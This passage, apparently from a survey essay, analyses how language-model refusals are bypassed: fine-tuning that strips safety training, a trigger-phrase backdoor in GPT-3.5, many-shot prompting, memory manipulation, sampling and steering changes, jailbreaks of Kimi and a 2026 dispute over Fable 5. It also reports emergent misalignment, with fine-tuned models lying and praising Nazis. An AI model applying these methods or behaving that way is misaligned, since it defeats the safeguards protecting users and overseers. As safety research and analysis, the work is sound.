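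Training all the weights also made the models worse at other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%. This general damage may explain part of the loss of refusals. Qwen's results are better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because after 100 examples its MMLU score had fallen only from 74.3% to 69.7%, while the share of harmful requests it answered had risen more than eightfold.

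These studies provide stronger evidence that the models stopped refusing than that their answers would have helped users. Both used a language model to judge the answers, and such judges often count answers with little substance as successes. Guo and colleagues also tested only models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and they leave open whether the largest models would stop refusing as easily.

Choosing the training examples carefully helps a little. When Guo and colleagues used the 100 Alpaca examples that, by one measure, conflicted least with safety training, Llama still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when training a model to answer innocent questions it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones. For example, if the bookshop's endings model wrongly refuses an essay on Victorian weddings, training it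 to write the essay might also make it more likely to describe Jane's wedding.

### Why a little training can undo so much

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or its effects may depend on a small part of the weights. The model may also tend to revert to what it learned in pretraining, which used far more data. The similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data may matter too. More than one of these explanations could be true.

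Guo and colleagues' experiments fit the first explanation fairly well. They gave one version of Llama extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, and it then answered none of the harmful requests in their test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it answered 59.6% of them. When they then made every reply open with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", that share fell to 2.1%. Adding the phrase changed no weights and gave the model no new information about safety, so the model must still have been able to refuse. In a version with less extra safety training, the same phrase only reduced the share from 85.7% to 34.9%.

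A comparison of the model's activations before and after fine-tuning showed that the signal for refusal was still there, but the signal for compliance had become stronger. Replacing the final layer's activation at the start of the reply with the one from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuned models that take sound as input still detected harmful requests but no longer refused them.

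This resembles Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that, under role-play prompts, the model's activations still marked a request as harmful until shortly before the reply began. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning may therefore both interfere with the step between registering a request as harmful and refusing it, though a jailbreak prompt affects only one conversation while fine-tuning lasts until someone retrains the model. This is only a plausible connection, because the two studies used different measurements.

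If the refusals are suppressed rather than erased, they should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Qi and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5 Turbo when they mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data. The share of worst-rated answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, well above the original 5.5%. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues added the safety examples afterwards, but the models and tests also differed.

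The bookshop can easily repair the model if it tests it and notices the problem. Easy repair doesn't help when the person who altered the model wanted to remove its refusals. Someone with a copy of the weights can also weaken refusal by editing them directly, without further training.

### Training through a provider's service

A customer can fine-tune a model through its provider by uploading examples. The provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the resulting model but not to its weights. The bookshop could change the endings model's θ this way without seeing it, and other apps would go on using the original weights.

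The developer's classifiers would still check the answers. The developer can also screen the uploaded examples, add safety examples of its own, and test the retrained model before anyone uses it.

Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in several of these checks. OpenAI's screening in 2023 let through all 100 of their explicitly harmful examples. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 flagged every one when asked to judge them. But they also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, and fine-tuning on these still removed most refusals. Neither GPT-4 nor the other screening tools they tried flagged those ten. Screening can't do much about the Alpaca dataset either, because it contains nothing objectionable.

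Testing the finished model can also miss problems. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave mainly when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The model gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of the harmful instructions without the phrase and 63.3% with it, so an ordinary safety test would probably not have detected the change.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing, and the company may have changed its service since. *Safety Offset Learning* cites later research in which disguised training data got past screening, so screening remained difficult after GPT-3.5. If a provider suspects a customer, it can still read the training examples and withdraw the model, but a developer that has published its weights can't do either.

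### Access, persistence and remedy

| | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Fine-tuning through a provider | Altering an open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Usually an account | An account that allows fine-tuning | The weights, and hardware to run and alter them |
| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation | Until the provider withdraws the model | As long as anyone keeps the copy |
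| Who gets the changed behaviour | Whoever uses the prompt | Everyone who uses that version | Everyone who uses that copy |
| Effect on other behaviour | Ends with the conversation | Can appear in any conversation | Can appear in any conversation |
| Records | The provider's logs | The provider's logs and the training examples | None that the developer holds |
| Remedy | Retrain the model, update classifiers or close the account | Withdraw or repair that version | None for copies already downloaded |

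A prompt can last much longer than a conversation if people share it, as they did with DAN, but the provider can make it stop working for everyone at once. The developer of the endings model, for example, could retrain it until the 3 in its formula became 0.5. The model would then refuse the story with f = 1.5 σ(3.25), or 96%, of the time, so the prompt would rarely work for readers who had saved it.

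Providers don't always make such repairs. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have addressed the jailbreak while training the new model.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one, so a mistake in safety training does more harm. If the endings developer discovers that its model reveals the end of every novella, it can correct the hosted model that week, but downloaded copies will still reveal the endings years later.

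Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, and Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, have both called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. A hosted service's logs could help with that, but if someone runs an altered model privately, investigators have to find evidence elsewhere, such as on the person's own computer.

### Mindgard's jailbreaks of Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also runs the models for users itself. This makes Kimi a good test of the view that a prompt that gets round a model's refusals is hardly worth reporting if anyone can download the model and retrain it.

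In July 2026, Mindgard got two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report, describes the method only as complex instructions. Garraghan said that once jailbroken, the models would "freely offer up recommendations" on other harmful topics that nobody had raised. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27, wrote again a week later and published a blog post on September 12. Mindgard says Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked the company for comment. Moonshot is reviewing the findings.

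This was a jailbreak in the narrow sense, since Mindgard used instructions and did not change the weights. Nobody has shown how dangerous the answers were. Kauno diena's *„Pagalbininkas“: DI padės ir žmogžudystę suplanuoti, ir biologinį ginklą pasigaminti*, a Lithuanian account of the BBC report, notes that Mindgard did not prove the instructions would work. Mindgard argued that the safeguards should have kept the models from discussing these subjects at all.

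Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That can be true without contradicting Mindgard, because a refusal rate for plain requests is very weak evidence of how a model will respond to someone trying to get round its refusals. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested another Kimi model for FAR.AI and found that it complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under attack.

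These jailbreaks matter partly because few people can run the models themselves. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes open weights as AI you can run yourself "provided you have the hardware", a condition that is hard to meet for Kimi. K2.6 has about a trillion weights, and the compatible Dell machines listed on Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page are data-centre servers. Retraining a model of that size generally takes more hardware than running it. Someone who wants harmful advice but has only a laptop would have to use a hosted version, where a jailbreak may be the only way past the refusals.

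Mindgard believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers that host it and connect from there to the internet, possibly to launch cyberattacks. A private copy wouldn't give them this access, because the code would run on their own machine. Although bdnews24 doesn't report that anyone has used K2.6 this way, the possibility would be a reason to fix the jailbreak even if every user already had a copy of the weights.

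Fixing a jailbreak on Moonshot's service wouldn't fix it everywhere. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without one. If Moonshot stopped a jailbreak by improving its filter, the same prompt could still work on the other service. If Moonshot retrained the model instead, the other company would have to switch to the new weights to get the fix. Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights by July 27, the day of Mindgard's first email, so even a quick fix might have come too late for the first downloads.

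Some of what K3 would do may not have required a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it shortly before the weights were due for release. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. If K3 normally attempts such tasks, the problem is either a gap in the safeguards or a decision not to restrict them. K3 performed well below the strongest American models, which were tested with some safeguards switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American model.

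A model can be easy to jailbreak by prompting whether or not its weights are published. The headline of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* doesn't specify whether "manipulation" means prompting or retraining. The claim is plainly right for retraining but less clear for prompting, since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers host. Garraghan himself told Fox News that American models had shown comparable weaknesses, according to El Imparcial's *Moonshot AI investiga a su inteligencia artificial Kimi* (2026).

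Fixing a prompt does little to stop a well-funded group that has the weights, the hardware and people who know how to train a model. It can stop many more people who have only an account, and it protects businesses that build on a hosted Kimi and expect it to refuse. How much this helps depends on whether a few capable groups or many casual users pose the greater danger, which Mindgard's tests can't show.

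## Cases between prompting and altering a model

Some ways of getting around a refusal are hard to classify as changing either the context x or the weights θ. A long prompt can affect a model much as training does, and a saved instruction can last for months. Someone can also change how the system picks words while leaving both x and θ the same.

### A prompt filled with examples

Suppose a model is meant to withhold how novels end. A reader writes a script in which an imaginary assistant gives away the endings of 256 novels, adds her question about *Jane Eyre* at the bottom, and sends it all as one message. The model continues the pattern and gives away that ending too. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts of this kind with harmful questions in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently.

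On average, the chance P of a harmful answer depended on the number of examples, n, as follows:

−log P = C n^(−α) + K

C measures how unlikely the model is to comply after one example, α measures how quickly compliance becomes more likely as examples accumulate, and K is a constant. If the endings model had C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, it would reveal the ending 1.8% of the time after one example, 37% after 16 and 78% after 256. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made short prompts less likely to work but didn't reduce α. If training doubled C to 8, one example would work only 0.03% of the time, but 1,024 examples would still work 78% of the time.

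Models get better at harmless tasks in the same way as a prompt gives them more examples, so the jailbreak probably uses their ordinary ability to learn from context. Whether this learning amounts to a change of weights is partly a matter of description, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training*. In a simplified model, one layer gathers information from the context and passes a list of numbers to the next layer, which multiplies it by its weights W. Call the list a without the examples and a + d with them. Altered weights and no examples would give the same result:

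(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d), where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

The computer never calculates ΔW, and W doesn't change. ΔW also depends on a, which varies with the question, so the examples don't correspond to any single retrained model. The formula works for every prompt, so if it made the 256 endings a change of weights, it would make a request for rhyming couplets one too.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, go further and describe many-shot jailbreaks as "implicit malicious fine-tuning". In two small open-weight models, they found that the activations for one harmful question moved steadily towards those for harmless questions as they added examples to the prompt. But their mathematical argument relies on approximations, and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) reports that the order of examples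 affected a LLaMA model's predictions much more when they were in the prompt than when researchers trained the model on them.

The prompt is therefore a jailbreak in the narrow sense. Developers can also counter it without retraining. Chen and colleagues did so by adding one example of a refusal after the question. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes classifying and modifying the prompt before the model receives it. In one case, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The basic attack needed access to a programming interface, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't let users insert an invented conversation history.

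### Saved memories and custom instructions

Chat products often put saved memories into the context as a plain list of facts about the user, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). Custom instructions, which a user writes once in the settings, reach the model in much the same way. Both are part of the input x, even though they carry over from one conversation to the next.

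Suppose a reader falsely tells the endings model over several weeks that she teaches Victorian literature. The app saves this, and she then asks how *Jane Eyre* ends. Her question contains no trick, but the saved claim makes an answer more likely. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports tests in which users deliberately manipulated an assistant's memory. Attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time on average without memory and between about 18% and 25% with it.

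This reader has jailbroken the model in the narrow sense, because she used only text to get around a refusal. Xu and colleagues' formula, which compares a plain request with a transformed one, still works if the transformation can include text she supplied weeks earlier.

A real teacher might get the same answer without trying to bypass any safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how an honest, harmless history can make a model less likely to refuse. The fault then lies in how the app uses its memories. This fault may be common, since *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases where saved memories might reinforce a user's biases and found a median failure rate of 97%.

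### A system prompt written by an app builder

Xu and colleagues list the system prompt among the defences against jailbreaks, because an app builder can put safety instructions there. The bookshop could also use the system prompt to weaken a safeguard, for example by telling the endings model that every customer has finished every novel. Like retraining, this would affect all the app's customers and last until someone reversed it. But it would change only x, and it would not affect customers of other apps.

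If the developer made its rule about endings a default that app builders may switch off, the bookshop is using the product as intended. If app builders may not switch it off, the bookshop has jailbroken the model, and its customers may not know. NIST's definition fits this case poorly because it describes the attacker as the system's main user. The provider can still respond as it would to any other jailbreaker, by improving its safeguards or closing the bookshop's account.

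A bookshop that writes no instructions about endings at all hasn't jailbroken anything. It has only declined to add a safeguard of its own.

### Changed sampling settings

One sampling setting is the temperature, t. The system that runs the model raises each token's probability p to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the endings model's reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal (95%) or with the ending (5%). At a temperature of 2, the chances become 81% and 19%, although x and θ are unchanged.

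Huang and colleagues (2023) varied the temperature and two settings that exclude less probable tokens, top-k and top-p, and called this a jailbreak in the title of their paper, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which reuses their set-up, takes one answer at each of 49 settings and rates them all with a safety scorer. Some of the successes may therefore come from repeated attempts, as with the plain requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent 50 times each.

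The effect of temperature also varies between models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts succeeded more often at higher temperatures on two small models, with a sharp rise above 0.8 on one set of prompts. But when Wei and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1, their best jailbreaks gave much the same results.

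A setting such as temperature isn't part of the text the model reads, so changing it falls just outside the narrow sense of "jailbreak". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* uses the wider term "inference-stage attacks" for both changed settings and adversarial prompts. That seems a better label than "jailbreak". On a hosted service, changing a setting is similar in practice to using an adversarial prompt, because the change lasts for one request and the provider can record it or withdraw the setting. The provider could also use the method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which returns the model's most probable reply, whatever the temperature, if that reply begins as a refusal.

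### Intervention on a model's activations

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can change its activations while it generates text, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one layer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering consistently changes how often jailbreaks succeed. The vectors partly overlap with the direction in the activations linked to refusal.

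An operator can accidentally weaken refusals this way. *Steering Externalities* (2026) suggests that steering for a harmless purpose can make the model less likely to refuse in its first few words, after which it tends to carry on answering. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering as a defense, so that the model refuses harmful requests and then offers a constructive alternative.

Steering can have the same effect as editing a model's weights, even though it changes neither x nor θ. Suppose the layer computes Wz + b, where z is its input and b is a list of numbers fixed in training. Adding v gives Wz + (b + v), as if someone had edited b, which is part of the model's weights. Unlike ΔW, this edit is the same for every question, so an operator could save it permanently and get the same answers as with steering. It would be odd to call steering a jailbreak in the narrow sense because it leaves x and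 θ unchanged, but not the saved edit.

The narrow sense of jailbreaking therefore has to require that an attack works only through input, not just that it leaves the weights unchanged. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, classing changes to activations and changes to weights together as "model tampering", separate from attacks through input. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also tests the two kinds of change together.

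### Fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts

Someone could fine-tune the endings model on conversations in which a user asks for a story about a librarian and the model recites a last chapter. The librarian story would then work almost every time. *Jailbreak-Tuning* tested this combination of training and prompting on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most harmful results usually came from training on prompts that pressed the model to be helpful, then using the same prompts on the trained model. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge retained it.

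Even a harmless phrase could make the training more effective. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale after training on plain harmful examples. It scored 0.7 or more when the training examples and the test questions both included the same style instruction, such as a request for a formal answer. Asking for a formal answer isn't a jailbreak, so the training must have given the phrase this effect.

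Jailbreak-tuning therefore counts as a jailbreak only in the broad sense, although its second step is a prompt. The two steps seem to exploit related weaknesses, because prompts that worked better on the original models also tended to be more effective in training. However, few of the prompts worked well on their own, so this evidence is limited.

### "Jailbroken" models in research papers

Researchers often call a retrained model "jailbroken". Che and colleagues write that fine-tuning on ten examples "could jailbreak GPT-3.5", although they distinguish tampering with a model from attacking it through its input. MITRE also uses "jailbroken" for altered models that people share online.

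Calling one group in an experiment "jailbroken" can mislead. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that one such model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

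Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with others that they called "jailbroken". They had fine-tuned the jailbroken models on data in which 98% of the answers were harmless and 2% complied with a harmful request, according to yongzx's blog post *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*. The insecure-code models refused harmful requests more often than the jailbroken ones but behaved worse overall in tests that included innocent questions and checks for lying and power-seeking. Counting only refusals would have made the insecure-code models look safer.

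An endings model that was "jailbroken" in this sense would have lost the restriction that a jailbreak is meant to defeat, so it would tell customers how *Jane Eyre* ends if they asked. The counterpart of an insecure-code model might keep that restriction and refuse to reveal the ending, but lie to customers about the shop's opening hours.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more evidence that answering every query is different from being generally misaligned. It describes a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and learned to answer everything. The model gave misaligned answers in 7% of tests, all in a few narrow areas. It was not "jailbroken", even in the broad sense, because it had no trained refusals to remove.

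Training a model on bad examples doesn't always produce emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was very sensitive to minor features of the training data, and that differences in answer length largely explained how quickly it seemed to disappear.

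Misaligned behaviour can also occur without any retraining. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice and then asked it about other subjects. Misaligned replies were 30 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers than when it appeared as documents. Several other models showed no such difference. Bad behaviour alone is therefore not enough to tell whether someone has changed a model's weights or its context.

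Someone who knows only the narrow sense of "jailbreaking" could read Betley and colleagues' comparison as evidence about models given a jailbreak prompt, but they didn't test any such models. Calling their "jailbroken" models "fine-tuned to comply" would avoid the confusion.

### The argument between the broad and narrow senses

The main argument for the broad sense is that the outcome is the same for the developer. If the endings model reveals what happens to Jane, the safeguard has failed, whether the cause was a prompt or retraining. Testing a model against one kind of attack can also help predict how well it resists the other. Che and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B to lose hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover it with five input attacks and six kinds of tampering. Models that were vulnerable to certain kinds of tampering also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks.

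But the same experiments show that using one word for both input attacks and tampering can hide a large difference between them. One of the training methods reduced the model's score on multiple-choice biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, while the best tampering raised it to 66%. A developer who reported that this model "resists jailbreaks" would be right if the term covered only input attacks, but badly wrong if it also covered tampering.

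People who prefer the narrow sense point out that access, evidence and remedy differ between prompting and retraining. Retraining leaves investigators an altered model, and often a set of training examples, to examine, whereas a jailbreak prompt leaves only the conversation, if anyone kept it. In one case from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an automated auditor inspected 6,000 training examples, compared the retrained model with the original, and found that the retrained model still refused plainly malicious requests but wrote more vulnerable code.

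The best objection is that these differences depend more on who runs the model than on whether someone changed the prompt or the weights. Fine-tuning through a provider may require only an account, and the provider can trace and undo it. If someone uses a prompt to jailbreak a private copy, the developer has no record of it and nothing it can withdraw.

That objection is largely right about evidence and partly right about access and remedy. But a successful prompt still exposes a weakness in the safeguards as the developer released them, while retraining exposes a weakness in the fine-tuning service or a risk of publishing the weights. The narrow sense of "jailbreaking" is therefore the better default, as long as it covers only attacks that work through input alone, though the broad sense suits a catalogue of threats such as MITRE's.

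| Case | What changes | Who can do it | How long it lasts | Narrow jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filled with examples | Context | A user, often through a programming interface | One conversation | Yes |
| Saved memories and custom instructions | Context | The account's user | Until someone deletes them | Yes, if the user meant to get round a refusal |
| App builder's system prompt | Context, for all the app's customers | The app builder | Until the builder rewrites it or loses access | Yes, if it defeats a hard rule |
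| Sampling settings | How the system picks tokens | Anyone who can adjust the settings | One request | No, but close |
| Intervention on activations | Activations | Whoever runs the model | As long as the operator applies it | No |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Weights, then context | Anyone with a fine-tuning service or a copy of the weights | As long as the retrained version exists | No, broad sense only |
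| Fine-tuning to comply, as in Betley and colleagues' comparison | Weights | Anyone with a fine-tuning service or a copy of the weights | As long as the retrained version exists | No, broad sense only |

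## The Fable 5 dispute of 2026 and the scales for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a prompt, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The dispute was over whether the prompt had bypassed anything important. It wasn't about the broad and narrow senses of "jailbreak", because nobody had altered the weights. Anthropic and other companies then began drafting scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

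### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

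On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The formal directive came at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access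 to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier.

### "Fix this code"

Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws, but produced patches when the researchers asked it to fix the code.

The fullest public description is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company, wrote it after reading the Amazon paper. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. After getting the patches, they took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

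In Anthropic's slightly less innocent description, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, because developers often test a patch by attempting the attack it is meant to stop.

A patch can also help an attacker. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that the model had to find the flaws before it could fix them, so someone could use the same request to find weaknesses in other people's software. Similarly, suppose a reader gives the endings model a summary of *Jane Eyre* in which Jane marries St John, and asks it to correct any mistakes. The model would have to reveal the ending to correct the summary, even though the reader asked for proofreading.

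### The government's case and Amazon's part in it

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on X on June 13, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

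The argument depends on its first premise, that the prompt gave access to the most dangerous things Mythos can do. If it did, "serious" is the right word. But Sacks presented his account as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, and Moussouris, who thought she was the only outside expert to have read the paper, disputed it.

An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The government therefore seems to have judged the bypass largely by how capable the bypassed model was. By that standard, officials could treat a prompt as an emergency on Fable 5 and ignore it on a weaker model, even if both models gave the same answer.

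The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection to the decision, but CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind it. Tom's Hardware also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Such access would be a reason to restrict Mythos, but it doesn't affect whether "fix this code" is a jailbreak.

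Amazon has not said publicly how serious it considers the finding. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios' sources, however, say that Amazon showed officials how to reach parts of Mythos that threaten national security. Amazon had conflicting interests, because it has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it stood to lose if Fable 5 went offline, but a dangerous model could also harm the systems Amazon runs for many companies and public bodies. Kahn adds that it is unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

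### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and that even a real but narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to a recall.

For the first claim, Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

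This is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the prompt. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so other models would probably find many of them. A harder test would ask Fable 5 to fix code containing a flaw that no other model can find. If it did so, the same three words would have given access to something Anthropic wants to withhold. Anthropic's account would be much stronger if a classifier stopped it. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

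The second claim appears in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it had aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or findable only with a lot of resources, and to monitor use so that it could shut down attacks. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wouldn't fix the problem when asked. The company says that it had received only verbal evidence by then.

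Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the finding minor, since it had just lost its newest product. But it then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The fix may also withhold less than the figure suggests. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The user may still get the patches unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request.

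### Katie Moussouris's case

Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed a guardrail. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. She predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier suggests that she was wrong about the fix, since it blocks the reported technique, but at least partly right about the effect on defenders.

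Her argument from purpose isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can send "fix this code" as easily as a defender, and the model can't tell them apart. Fable 5 had also refused the first request, which weakens her case because it shows that some safeguard was there. Her argument from availability is stronger. She says that other models, including foreign and open-weight ones beyond the reach of US export controls, can do the same work or soon will, so the controls mostly hurt defenders.

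Anthropic alone chose Moussouris as a reviewer, sending her the report privately and asking for her opinion. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Her company helps organisations handle software vulnerabilities, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls. She had also long objected to this kind of rule. International controls on "intrusion software" in 2013 had accidentally covered ordinary defensive work, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

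About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls. The signers conceded that Anthropic's Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that the models are uniquely good at it. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have made matters worse because the administration saw her as a political opponent.

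### The safety margin

Anthropic says the Amazon technique got past blocks on requests in a "safety margin", which the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless. Classifiers make mistakes, so a developer that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some of them. It will miss fewer if it also blocks requests that merely resemble harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

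Suppose the endings classifier screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 ask for an ending. With a small margin, it catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 99 (1%) of the other 9,900. With a large margin, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 495 (5%). The larger margin reduces missed requests from 10 to 1, but raises the share of blocked messages that are harmless from 52% to 83%.

The larger the margin, the less it means that someone has got past the filter, because more of what lies behind it is harmless. (Attackers don't choose requests at random, so these shares don't show what they would obtain.)

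Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by how far they get.

| Kind | What it unblocks | On the endings model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Something in the safety margin, or sometimes something ambiguous | A reader learns where Jane lives after leaving Thornfield, which the classifier blocks only as a precaution |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | A prompt reveals the ending of *Jane Eyre* but doesn't work on other novels |
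| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | One prompt reveals the ending of any novel |

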